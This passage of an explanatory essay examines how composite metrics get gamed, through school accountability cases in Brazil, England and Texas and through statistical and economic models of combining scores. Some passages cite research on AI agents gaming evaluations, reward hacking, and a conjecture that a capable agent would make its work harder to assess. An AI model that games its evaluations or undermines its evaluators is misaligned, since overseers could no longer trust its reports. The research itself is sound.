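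The same arithmetic gives schools a new incentive to pass pupils who have not learned enough. Rangel (2022), in a thesis on artificially raised pass rates, notes that a school can do this to lift its Ideb in the short term and meet its targets. In the example, if the school stopped failing its 20 weakest pupils, its pass rate would immediately rise to 100%. If those pupils had not yet reached a tested grade, the school's average score would stay at 5 and its index would rise from 4.0 to 5.0. When they did sit the test, the index would fall to 4.6, still well above 4.0, even though nobody in the school had learned anything extra.

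A higher pass rate is not always a sign of gaming. Repeating a year delays a child and may do little good, so a government could reasonably want schools to hold back fewer pupils whatever their test scores. But the index rises by the same amount whether a school passes more pupils because they have learned more or because it has lowered its standards. To tell the two apart, an outsider has to look at the pass rate and the test score separately, as on a dashboard.

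The arithmetic shows what schools have a reason to do, but not how many of them did it or whether Ideb protected weak pupils. *Ideb and the Challenges of Education as a Right*, a study of high schools in the state of Espírito Santo, argues that treating the index as the official measure of quality can contribute to exclusion and deepen inequality, problems that including the pass rate might have eased. But a study of one state's high schools can't settle the question for the whole country. The Brazilian Report says the latest results put pupils back where they were in 2019. That would be disappointing given that officials have been trying to raise the index since 2007, though the pandemic makes these results a poor test of the formula.

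### England's Progress 8 and the computer driving licence

England's Progress 8 had more components than Ideb and a built-in adjustment for the pupils a school started with. Ofsted's *Vocational qualifications, Progress 8 and gaming* (2018), a post by the national schools inspectorate, explains how it worked. Each pupil had eight subject slots in three groups:

- English and maths, which counted double.
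- The pupil's best three results from the English Baccalaureate subjects, a government list that includes sciences, languages, history and geography.
- Three "open" slots, which could hold other GCSEs (the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16) or vocational qualifications that the education department had approved.

The department added up these results for each pupil and compared the total with that of pupils across England who had done equally well at the end of primary school. It divided the difference by ten, because the double weights made eight subjects count as ten, and then averaged the results across the school's pupils. A score of zero meant that pupils made about average progress, and a score of 0.5 meant that they did half a grade better per subject than similar pupils elsewhere.

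The design blocked some of the older tricks. Every pupil's results counted, not only those of pupils near a pass mark, and a school that picked able pupils gained little because they were compared with other able pupils. A school could not drop maths or swap its science results for something easier without losing points, but it had plenty of choice over what filled the open slots.

Many schools chose the European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL), a certificate in using ordinary office software. In the school tables it counted as much as a GCSE, which normally takes two years of study. Critics claimed that schools could teach it in as little as three days, according to reports in the education magazine Tes, including *Fast-track ECDL IT qualification dropped from league tables after ‘gaming’ fears* (2017). ECDL grades also earned generous points. *Some MATs look to have been hit hard by the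 withdrawal of ECDL* (2018), an analysis by the school data research group FFT Education Datalab, describes the value of these grades as out of line with the same pupils' GCSE results.

A school could raise its Progress 8 score by entering pupils for the ECDL. Suppose a pupil would have earned a grade 5 in a third open subject and instead takes an ECDL worth the equivalent of a 7. The two extra points, divided by ten, raise the pupil's score by 0.2. If every pupil made the same gain, the school's score would also rise by 0.2, perhaps after a few days of teaching. The school could also use the hours it saved to teach English and maths, which counted double.

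FFT Education Datalab calculated that by 2016 almost one in five pupils finishing that stage of school had taken the ECDL. Entry rates varied enormously between academy trusts, the organisations that run groups of state schools. Tes reported concerns that schools were entering entire year groups. One might expect a school that chose the ECDL for its pupils' sake to enter only some of them.

After Ofsted raised concerns, the exams regulator looked into the teaching time, and in early 2017 the government announced that the ECDL would not count in the 2018 tables. The schools minister, Gibb (2017), explained in *Primary Education*, a written answer to Parliament, that a review had concluded the ECDL "no longer demonstrated the characteristics of a Technical Award", the category under which it had counted in the tables. A head teachers' union warned that some schools that had begun teaching the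 course the previous September might have to revise their pupils' subject choices.

Removing the ECDL was a rough test of whether it had reflected real progress. If it had, schools that relied on it should have been able to find another subject in which their pupils did as well. Schools Week's *Progress 8 scores plummet at schools that used controversial ECDL qualification* reported Datalab figures showing that scores fell instead. Among schools that had entered at least 90% of their pupils in 2017, the average score fell from 0.20 to −0.04 the following year, which took them from clearly above the national average to slightly below it. Among schools that had entered between 80% and 89%, it fell from 0.04 to −0.11.

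Some of that fall may have had other causes. Schools with unusually high scores tend to drop back the next year by chance alone, and FFT Education Datalab's *The impact of changes to Progress 8 in 2018* (2018) observed that a few heavy users of the ECDL improved. But academy trusts with higher ECDL entry rates were also more likely to see their scores fall. Schools Week reported that, among the trusts that had entered most of their pupils, the largest fall was at the Inspiration Trust, whose founder, Lord Agnew, was by then the minister for academies.

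Progress 8 was still harder to game than a score that let schools choose all eight subjects. The ECDL could fill only one of the eight slots and counted for a tenth of the total. That limited the distortion to a fraction of a grade per subject, but this was enough to change a school's position in the tables. Because the method was legal and easy, a school that refused to use it fell behind those that did.

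### Easy certificates and career readiness in Texas

Texas now grades schools and districts from A to F, based partly on the share of graduates who are ready for college, a career or the military. According to *College, Career, and Military Readiness*, a guide to the measure, a graduate counts as ready after meeting the standard in any one of several ways. The list published by Region 10 ESC, one of the regional agencies that support Texas schools, includes good results on college entrance or advanced exams, college credits, an associate degree (usually two years of college work) and an "industry-based certification" in a trade or skill.

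The word "any" makes this measure very different from Progress 8. English schools had to fill every slot, so each extra subject gave them more to do, whereas each extra route in Texas gives schools another way to succeed. A school under pressure needs to find only the easiest route. A graduate who earns a simple certificate and does nothing else on the list counts as much as one who finishes an associate degree. Adding measures this way makes a target easier to reach and probably easier to game.

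The state's 2025–30 list has 523 certificates, according to Region 14 ESC, another of the regional agencies. In the 2027 ratings, schools may also count graduates who qualify solely through an expiring certificate from the previous list, up to 20% of their graduates or five people, whichever is more. A high school with 400 graduates could therefore count up to 80 of them as ready on that basis alone.

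Texas plans further limits, including a 5% cap from 2028 on certificates it places in "Tier 3", and different weights for the various readiness routes from 2031 (Region 4 ESC, 2026). When three school administrators asked in early 2025 for every certificate to count, the Texas Education Agency refused, partly arguing that certificates should meet set criteria "in order to ensure value for students".

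Such rules suggest that the state did not trust every certificate equally. But they do not show how many schools pushed pupils towards easy certificates to raise their ratings, or whether those pupils would otherwise have done something more useful. The only evidence of gaming here is the incentive and the official response, which is much weaker than the evidence that schools gamed the ECDL. Following graduates into work would provide better evidence. Good Reason Houston (2025) has begun such a study with the University of Houston, tracking pupils' college enrolment, jobs and earnings to find which school experiences best predict a living wage.

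### What accountability did for pupils' later lives

The strongest evidence that rating schools can achieve more than better gaming comes from Texas in the 1990s, the time and place of the supposed miracle. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues used administrative records to follow pupils from Texas public high schools into adulthood. Schools at risk of the lowest rating, "Low Performing", raised their pupils' scores on the high-stakes exams. Those pupils were later more likely to have attended college and completed a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25.

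A school can drill pupils for an exam or alter their answer sheets, but it cannot manipulate what they earn several years after they leave. So at least part of the improvement must have been real. This does not contradict Klein and colleagues, who studied younger pupils and also found some progress on NAEP. Scores can exaggerate a real improvement, much as Soviet output figures did.

The benefit depended on whether a school was trying to avoid the lowest rating or reach a higher one. Deming and colleagues found that pressure to reach a higher rating had no overall effect on pupils' later education or earnings, but had large negative effects on the lowest-scoring pupils. According to a summary by Education Next (2015), disadvantaged pupils at schools "seeking recognition for high performance" lost both education and income.

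One plausible explanation is that a school near the bottom has so many weak pupils that it cannot improve its rating without teaching them. A school that is doing fairly well has fewer, and may find it easier to move them into special education or otherwise leave them out of the count. If so, the same ratings led one group of schools to teach their weakest pupils and another to exclude them, and the pupils in the second group were still worse off for it at 25.

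## Why might several measures be harder to game than one?

The statistical argument for judging people on several measures is that the errors in different measures partly cancel out in an average. The economic argument is that people neglect work that doesn't count towards their score, so a score that covers more of the work should leave less of it neglected. Both arguments are sound under certain conditions, but gaming tends to break those conditions.

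### How averaging reduces error

Suppose each indicator equals a school's true quality plus a random error, and the errors have a standard deviation of s (roughly, their typical size). If the errors are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the others, the error in the average of n indicators has a standard deviation of s/√n. If s is 10 points, averaging 25 indicators reduces the typical error to 2 points. A school is then much less likely to top the table by luck.

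Errors often share a cause, however. If the correlation between any two errors is r, the variance of the average (the square of its error) is:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The same quantity can be written as rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. Adding indicators shrinks only the part divided by n, so the variance never falls below rs², however many indicators there are. With s = 10, the errors are:

| Number of indicators | Error if r = 0 | Error if r = 0.3 |
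|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from 5 indicators to 100 removes barely one point of error, and 25 indicators are only about as accurate as three independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that, in general, a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

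### Why gaming makes errors correlated

Gaming tends to raise r, because one trick may improve many indicators at once. Chicago teachers who altered one section of an exam could alter the others on the same answer sheets, and Soviet managers who inflated output also inflated labour productivity. A statistician who checked a set of indicators before anyone attached rewards to them might find their errors almost independent, but that could change once the rewards arrived.

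Gaming also pushes scores in one direction, whereas luck pushes some up and others down. If a trick adds 20 points to one of 25 indicators, the average rises by 0.8 points, which hardly matters. If the same trick works on ten of them, the average rises by 8 points, four times the error that independent luck would leave. The difficulty of gaming the average therefore depends on how many separate tricks a person needs, which may be far fewer than the number of indicators.

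The same condition applies to catching false claims. If each of K independent checks has a probability p of exposing a false claim, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^K. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work for one person over a long period, uses this figure as an upper limit on how often an agent will game its performance review. The paper assumes that the agent loses at least as much by getting caught as it would gain from a successful lie. With p = 0.3, a false claim has a 70% chance of passing one check but only a 17% chance of passing five. If all five checks rely on the same falsified record, the chance stays at 70%. The formula also assumes that one failed check is enough to reject the claim, whereas in an average, high scores on other measures can make up for a low one.

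### When one huge error decides the ranking

Averaging works best when very large errors are extremely rare. Extreme values are similarly rare in adult heights, so if two strangers have an unusually large combined height, both are probably tall. But if two strangers have a combined wealth of a billion dollars, one of them almost certainly has nearly all of it. Statisticians call distributions like that of wealth heavy-tailed, because extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve.

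Heavy-tailed errors become more dangerous the harder people search for a high score. Suppose one in every thousand ways of running an organisation happens to exploit a flaw that adds hundreds of points to its score. A manager who tries ten ways has about a 1% chance of finding one that does, while a manager who tries 5,000 has about a 99% chance. Once found, it will outscore every honest improvement.

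In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two theorems about selecting options whose score exceeds a cutoff, where the score is the sum of true value and an independent error. The paper is mainly about training AI models, but the theorems apply to any selection of this kind. If the error has light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options rises without limit as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the selected options end up no better on average than options chosen at random. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the cases in between, where further optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to that of true value.

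Harm is possible because, among very high scorers, the worst candidates may have the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, explains why. If the cutoff is 50 points and true merit ranges from 0 to 10, a candidate with no merit needs an error of at least 50 to pass, and one with a merit of 10 needs an error of at least 40. When errors follow a power law, those above a given minimum exceed it by a fixed proportion on average, say 40%. The candidates with no merit who pass will then average 70 points, while the best will average 56 + 10, or 66.

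El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective to be when errors follow a power law and merit has an upper limit. If score and merit have a correlation of 0.9, narrowing the choice beyond about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. But the rule is sensitive to its assumptions. For one very accurate score, it predicts harm beyond about the top 0.4%, but when merit also followed a power law, harm appeared only around the top one in four million.

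### What an average does with heavy tails

In a brief passage among their suggestions for future research, El-Mhamdi and Hoang say they expect averaging several measures to reduce ordinary errors, and they think it is harder to game several evaluators at once than to game one. But they warn that the average will be as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed component. If one of 25 indicators is wrong by 1,000 points, the average is wrong by 40, far more than the usual error of 2. Averaging makes an error of a given size rarer, but someone who searches widely enough will still find one.

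They therefore recommend robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values. The median is the simplest example. If a school scores near 50 on 24 indicators and 1,050 on another, its median score is still near 50. Many public indices already limit each component to a fixed scale, such as 0 to 100, which also stops one extreme value from dominating.

Neither method helps much against a trick that raises most indicators by a believable amount. A median also gives people a reason to neglect some of their work, because the twelve lowest of 25 scores could fall to zero without changing the median.

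### Errors that depend on the goal

All the theorems described so far assume that error is independent of true merit, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems to be false in practice. In public services, the worst performers often have the most to gain from gaming. In Chicago, for instance, the threat of probation increased cheating mainly in weak classes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also proved that the damage has no limit in some cases where the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors.

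*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that merit and error are independent in two cases. In one, both are normally distributed and merit varies more than error, so selecting for a higher score keeps raising merit whether the two are positively or negatively correlated. If merit has a variance of 4 and error a variance of 1, raising a high cutoff by one point adds about 0.8 points of merit when the two are independent, about 0.7 when their covariance is +1, and 1 when it is −1. The correlation between score and merit among the top scorers still falls towards zero as the cutoff rises, so a falling correlation does not prove that the target is doing harm.

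In their other case, merit has a light-tailed distribution with an average of 1, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large when merit is small. As the cutoff rises, the average merit of the selected options falls towards zero, the lowest value possible. It falls faster if the error's tail is somewhat lighter. In one setting of the model, the average merit at a cutoff of 10 is 0.01, and a lighter tail reduces it to 0.001. The danger a target poses therefore depends on how the error is linked to merit as well as on the error's tail.

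Majka and El-Mhamdi also leave the combination of several measures to future work, though they think it may be key to weakening Goodhart's law. The averaging formulas and the results about a single score are proved, but the idea that combining measures protects a goal from a determined gamer remains a conjecture. The theory gives reason to look for trouble in shared sources of data, in components with no upper limit, and among the people with the worst true results.

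### Why people neglect what nobody measures

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or the ability to speak and write well. A bonus for test scores may make the teacher work harder, but it also means the teacher gives up more pay for every hour spent on anything else.

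Their model gives the best size for the bonus. In the simplest case, where the test is accurate or the teacher does not mind risk, it is:

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

Suppose an extra hour spent on basic skills is worth B₁ = $30 to the school, an hour spent on higher-level thinking is worth B₂ = $40, and each extra hour on basic skills takes k hours away from higher-level thinking. The best hourly bonus for basic skills is then B₁ − kB₂. If k is a half, that is $10, far below the $30 the teaching is worth. If k is one, the formula gives −$10. A negative bonus would reward bad results, and teachers could easily lower test scores to collect it, so the school does best to pay no bonus, even though basic skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. But the tasks may also support each other, for example if teaching children to read makes it easier to teach them to argue. If k is −¼, the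 best bonus rises to $40.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a more extreme case, in which a builder is renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and without any care the job is worthless. Because the builder can switch effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed draws all the effort away from care. Fixed pay is therefore best, even if the builder does not mind risk. This assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and is willing to divide it as the owner asks.

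Holmstrom and Milgrom point to a pattern in American fast food that fits their theory. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales, while the managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. An owner loses money if the restaurant's long-term value declines, but a manager paid by monthly sales might let the restaurant's building and reputation deteriorate. The pattern does not test the theory, since franchisees and managers may differ in other ways.

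### When an extra measure helps

An extra measure helps most when it covers valuable work that the existing rewards draw people away from. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that contracts for commercial buildings often include incentives for finishing on time, while contracts for home renovation seldom do. They suggest that commercial work is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality, which makes rewarding speed less risky. Similarly, factories that pay workers per item often inspect the items carefully to keep workers from neglecting quality. But even when a factory gets both quantity and quality, its workers may wear out the machines, so an extra measure can shift the neglect somewhere else.

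Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied this reasoning to AI systems. In their model, an agent cares partly about the score and partly about the real goal. They proved that when the score covers only some of the aspects of quality that matter, the agent puts too little effort into the others. The agent may also neglect a scored aspect that is given too little weight.

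An extra measure can help one task and hurt another. Suppose a teacher has 40 hours to divide among three equally important tasks. The score and her own sense of the job motivate her equally, and she divides her time in proportion to her total motivation for each task. She then spends twice as long on a task with a full reward as on a task with none. Without any rewards, she would spend about 13 hours on each.

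| What the score rewards | Reading | Maths | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 20 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Reading and maths, with a full reward for each | 16 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| Reading and maths, sharing one reward equally | 15 hours | 15 hours | 10 hours |

Adding a full reward for maths corrects the neglect of maths but takes two more hours from curiosity. Dividing the existing reward between reading and maths avoids that further loss. A composite with a fixed total reward may therefore do less damage than a series of separate bonuses, partly because it weakens the reward for each component.

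Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score gives an agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. This seems too pessimistic for a composite with a published formula, since the agent can see what each component adds. Wang and Huang also acknowledge that effort on a scored aspect can improve a related unscored one, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and clarity, though the unscored aspect will still be somewhat neglected unless the two match perfectly.

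Their model of neglect assumes that the agent cannot affect the evaluator. They conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable agent will start putting effort into making its work harder to assess. Adding measures could then be self-defeating, because the agent might weaken the evaluation faster than its designers could extend it.

The people being judged may also control which extra measures are available. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (2024) models an employer who does not know that a useful measure exists unless the worker reveals it. The employer always gains from knowing more measures, but the worker prefers to hide those that would show when a job was unusually easy, since they would lower the worker's pay. Soviet managers had the same reason to hide spare capacity from planners. An evaluator who relies on people to volunteer the measures they are judged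 by may therefore get a long list that lacks the most revealing ones.

### When weaker rewards are better

If nobody can measure the neglected work, the remaining option is to reward the measured work less. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that rewarding one task becomes less desirable as competing tasks become harder to measure. Other models support similar conclusions. In the computer simulation in Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2019), corruption settled at a level that depended on how much of the goal the measure captured and how strongly people cared about the goal itself. Effort was highest when competition was moderate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves "Goldilocks' Law": an imperfect target can improve on existing performance if the agent pursuing it is constrained enough, although a very capable agent may cause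 disaster.

These models do not show that weak rewards are always best. In 1990s Texas, schools under pressure to avoid the lowest rating improved their pupils' later education and earnings, so a weaker threat might have left those pupils worse off. The case for weakening a reward is strongest when the unmeasured work is essential, competes with the measured work for time and would get done reasonably well without a bonus.

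Employers can sometimes keep strong rewards by dividing the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, when tasks can be separated, it is best to give the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to another. A school could pay one teacher for results in basic skills and give a colleague a fixed salary to teach discussion and writing. The teacher on results pay would then have no discussion time to cut. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and often they can't. For example, a worker paid for speed can take less care over the same piece of work.

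## Does it matter how the separate scores are combined?

An aggregation rule is the formula that combines a composite's separate scores into one. It determines how far a good result in one area can make up for a bad result in another, which affects where people gain most from honest work and from cheating. Some rules make it pointless to fake a single component, but no rule helps much when people can easily fake them all.

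### Four ways to combine scores

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to one. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, which is the square root for two scores and the cube root for three. (Brazil's school index also multiplies its components, but without taking a root.) The minimum is simply the lowest score. A fourth rule counts how many scores reach a threshold. The table applies each rule to a balanced pair of scores and a lopsided pair:

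| Rule | 50 and 50 | 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 30 |
| Minimum | 50 | 10 |
| Number of scores of at least 40 | 2 | 1 |

The rules differ in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far a gain on one component can offset a loss on another. A review by da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, treats the first three rules as members of one family:

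M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The x's are the scores and the w's are the weights. The formula gives the average when p is 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to negative infinity. With equal weights, offsetting a small loss on component j requires a gain on component k that is (xₖ/xⱼ)^(1−p) times as large. If the country with scores of 90 and 10 loses a little on its weaker component, it needs an equal gain on the other to offset the loss under an average, and a gain nine times as large under a geometric mean. Under the minimum, no gain on the other component is enough.

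The best-known way of counting thresholds is the Alkire–Foster method, named after the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster. The United Nations uses it for the Multidimensional Poverty Index, which has ten indicators, including nutrition, school attendance, drinking water and electricity. The UN counts a household as poor if it misses the thresholds for indicators that carry at least a third of the total weight. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average weighted share of indicators on which they are deprived. If 30% of people are poor and that average is 50%, the index is 0.15.

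Because the method starts with households, one family's comfort cannot offset another's hunger. But the index misses some real improvements. If a government connects a poor household to electricity, the index falls, as it should, but connecting a household that lacked only electricity does not change the index, because that household never counted as poor.

### How the Human Development Index is built

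The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how the Human Development Index (HDI) combines health, education and income. The agency first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1. A life expectancy of 20 years scores 0 and one of 85 years scores 1, so Benin's 60.8 years give it a health score of 0.628.

Education has two indicators. A child starting school in Benin can expect 10.4 years of schooling, which scores 0.578 against a maximum of 18. Adults there have had 3.2 years on average, which scores 0.213 against a maximum of 15. UNDP takes the plain average of the two scores, 0.396. Income per person is scored on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $75,000, so each extra dollar adds less as a country gets richer. Benin's $3,806 scores 0.550. Income above $75,000 adds nothing, so the nine countries above that ceiling in 2023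 could not have raised their HDI by exaggerating their income.

The HDI is the geometric mean of the three results, which for Benin is 0.515. Until 2010 UNDP used a plain average, which would give Benin 0.525 from the same figures. UNDP changed the formula because a plain average lets a gain in one dimension fully offset an equal loss in another. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from NYU's Development Research Institute, isolated the effect of the new formula and found that it noticeably lowered the scores of countries with a low HDI, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

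Rankings are often less sensitive to the formula than scores are. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues tried 17 methods on ten fictitious countries, most methods gave similar rankings, and the differences mainly affected countries with lopsided scores.

### Ravallion's objection

Any index that combines income with life expectancy implicitly puts a price on a year of life, which is the extra income per person that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated this price for the new HDI. It was about $9,000 in the richest countries, $5.51 in Liberia and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe's HDI would therefore have risen if life expectancy had fallen by a year and income had grown by 52 cents a person. The switch to a geometric mean lowered the price in all but eight of the 169 countries.

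The geometric mean was supposed to stop countries from neglecting their weakest dimension, and in a sense it did. Zimbabwe's weakest dimension was income, where its score was close to zero. A geometric mean rewards proportional gains, and a few cents raised that score by a large proportion. The result looks perverse because the weakest dimension happened to be income, and a tiny gain in income could offset the loss of years of life.

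The formula also makes the same gain in health count for more in some countries than in others. An extra year of life expectancy adds about 0.004 to Benin's HDI. It would add about 0.006 in a country with the same life expectancy but scores of 0.9 for education and income. Under a plain average, it would add about 0.005 in either country. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, compares the two formulas in this way and calls Ravallion's criticism "compelling".

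Ravallion argued in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new HDI also values schooling at many times its economic return. In Benin, one more year of expected schooling now raises the HDI almost as much as three more years of life. A government that cared only about its HDI would therefore try to enrol more children and keep them enrolled for longer, whether or not they learned anything. (It could also report false enrolment figures, but that is a problem with the data and not with the formula.)

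Ravallion proposed a different index to fix the trade-offs. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, a reply by the economist Eduardo Zambrano, found that Ravallion's index had more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produced less sensible rankings.

### Where an official would spend the effort

Formulas that give the same score today can still lead people to act very differently. Suppose an official is responsible for three services, A, B and C, each of which scores 50 out of 100, and has 60 units of effort to spend. The official can raise A's score by relabelling records, at a cost of 1 unit a point. B and C improve only through real work, which costs 3 units a point for B and 6 for C. All the averages and the minimum start at 50, but the best plans are:

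| Rule | A | B | C | Score | Real improvement in B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 53.3 | 50 | 67.8 | 3.3 points |
| Geometric mean | 100 | 53.3 | 50 | 64.4 | 3.3 points |
| Minimum | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 12 points |
| Number of scores of at least 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 2 of 3 | 10 points |

An average counts a point on every measure equally, so the official starts with the measure that takes the fewest units per point. Raising A to 100 uses 50 units, and the remaining 10 raise B by 3.3 points. The combined score rises by almost 18 points, although the services have hardly changed.

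The geometric mean leads to the same plan. It rewards proportional gains, and at the start one unit of effort raises A by 2%, B by 0.67% and C by 0.33%. As A rises, each further point is a smaller proportional gain, but effort spent on A still raises the mean most until A reaches three times B. With B at 50, that would be 150, which is above the top of the scale.

If the combined score is the lowest of the three, raising A alone doesn't help, because B and C keep the score at 50. The official has to raise all three together, which takes 10 units per point, so 60 units raise the score by 6 points. The official still fakes 6 points on A, but most of the effort goes into real work.

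The result of counting how many thresholds are passed depends on where designers set them. With a threshold of 60, the official can get A and B over the line using 40 units. C would need 60 more, so the remaining 20 units cannot raise the count. With a threshold of 70, the official can get only one over the line, and the way that uses the fewest units is to relabel A's records, which improves nothing.

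The geometric mean does better when the starting scores are uneven. If B and C start at 20 instead of 50, the official takes A to 85 and B to 28.3, which is 8.3 points of real improvement instead of the 3.3 that an average would still produce. The minimum produces even more real improvement. A is no longer the weakest component, so faking it would not raise the overall score, and the official spends everything on B and C, raising both to 26.7.

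### When the minimum stops working

The minimum relies on at least one component that people can raise only by doing the work. Suppose the official can also relabel records for C at 1 unit a point. Raising the minimum by a point now takes 5 units, and the best plan raises all three scores to 62. The real improvement is 12 points, all of it in B, which is the same total as before. If the official can also fake B at that rate, all three scores rise to 70 and nothing improves. An average would give the same result.

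Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, proved a more general result for composites that equal their lowest component score. In his model, each unit of effort spent on a trick changes each component by a fixed amount. If some mix of tricks raises every component by more than the effort it takes, the possible gain from gaming is unlimited. Otherwise, the gain cannot exceed the gap between a person's highest and lowest honest scores. An official whose honest scores are 30 for A and 50 for B and C can gain up to 20 points by faking A. People therefore have the strongest incentive to game the minimum when their weakest component is one they can fake.

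Using the minimum also makes tricks harder to discover by trial and error. Under an average, each trick that raises a component raises the overall score, so people can learn to game the components one by one. Under a minimum, when the component scores are balanced, a trick that raises only some of them doesn't raise the overall score. Prost compares this with HIV treatment, in which the other drugs still suppress a virus that resists one of them.

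Prost then simulated a system for ranking scientists by reputation. In one attack, a newcomer received 400 endorsements from fake accounts. The newcomer rose 42 percentage points in the ranking when the scores were combined with an average, but fell 16 with a geometric mean and 62 with a version of the minimum. The falls occurred because one component measured how trustworthy the endorsers were, and the fake accounts ruined that score. Small attacks could still work, since publishing five computer-generated papers raised an author's rank by 1 to 3 points under the minimum.

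This protection made the ranking of honest scientists less accurate. The correlation between their rank and their true quality was 0.62 under the average, 0.57 under the geometric mean and 0.51 under the minimum. When the data were a weaker guide to quality, the correlation was 0.49 under the average and 0.31 under the minimum. The geometric mean also made every attack Prost tried unprofitable, and it ranked honest scientists more accurately than the minimum did, so he does not conclude that the minimum is better. All of these figures come from invented data, so they show how the rules can behave, not how much gaming they would prevent in practice.

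The minimum is less accurate because it gives so much influence to the noisiest component. Suppose A, B and C all have a true value of 50. The official's superiors measure A and B exactly, but their measurement of C has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. In half of all years C comes out below 50 and sets the score, which otherwise stays at 50. The minimum will therefore average about 46, even though the true value of every component is 50. An average of the three would stay centred on 50, with a typical error of 3.3 points.

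Prost's remedy is to average several measures of the same thing before taking the minimum across different things. Averaging four independent measurements of C would halve its error and raise the average minimum to about 48. UNDP similarly averages two schooling indicators before combining education with health and income, though it combines the three with a geometric mean instead of taking the minimum.

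### Giving less weight to what people can manipulate

Designers who know which components people can fake may do better by changing the weights than by changing the formula. If A's weight falls to 10% and B and C get 45% each, a unit of effort adds 0.10 points to the average through A, 0.15 through B and 0.075 through C. The official then spends all 60 units on B, which rises to 70. That is 20 points of real improvement, compared with 12 under the minimum, but none of it is in C. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) that, in their model, if any reasonable scoring rule would lead people to put their effort where the designers want it, a weighted sum can too.

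It is hard to know how many units it takes to raise each score by a point. If the official finds a way to raise A by a point for half a unit by relabelling its records, A again raises the composite most per unit, and the new weights fail. Using the minimum score doesn't require this information, which is its main practical advantage.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) works out the best weights for a score meant only to predict quality. Its main example is credit scoring, where a scoring company combines several measures of a borrower's finances so that a lender can judge how reliable the borrower is. The borrower can distort each measure with some effort, for instance by using more credit cards for the same spending so that she seems to use less of her available credit. The more weight a measure has, the more she distorts it.

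Distortion does harm in this model only when some borrowers are better at it than others. If everyone were equally good at it, the lender could subtract the same amount from each borrower. When they differ, the lender can't tell a reliable borrower from an unreliable one who is good at manipulating her figures. Ball found that when a lender sees the individual measures, its decisions become less accurate as borrowers care more about the outcome.

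If a lender promised to rely less on a measure that borrowers distort, borrowers would distort it less. The measure would then be more informative, which would tempt the lender to break the promise. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, concluded that decision-makers should commit to underusing data that people can manipulate. A composite can provide some of that commitment, because a lender who sees only the total cannot give a component more weight later. Ball shows that the best score usually gives some components less weight than their accuracy would justify and others more, so that the total is still right on average. Other things being equal, it gives a component less weight when people differ more in their ability to distort it.

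The gain can be small, however. In one of Ball's examples, two measures are equally accurate, but people's ability to distort the second varies twice as much. Without manipulation, each would have a weight of 0.333. Solving his equations gives weights of about 0.338 and 0.285 for a lender who sees both measures, and 0.350 and 0.273 for the best composite. The composite recovers only about 1% of the accuracy that manipulation destroys. If the ability to distort the second measure varies ten times as much, it recovers about 3%. Choosing the weights at random helps only if people dislike the added risk. Ball says in MIT's *Ian Ball Is a Game Changer* that "you can't completely eliminate the effects" of strategic behaviour by adjusting a score.

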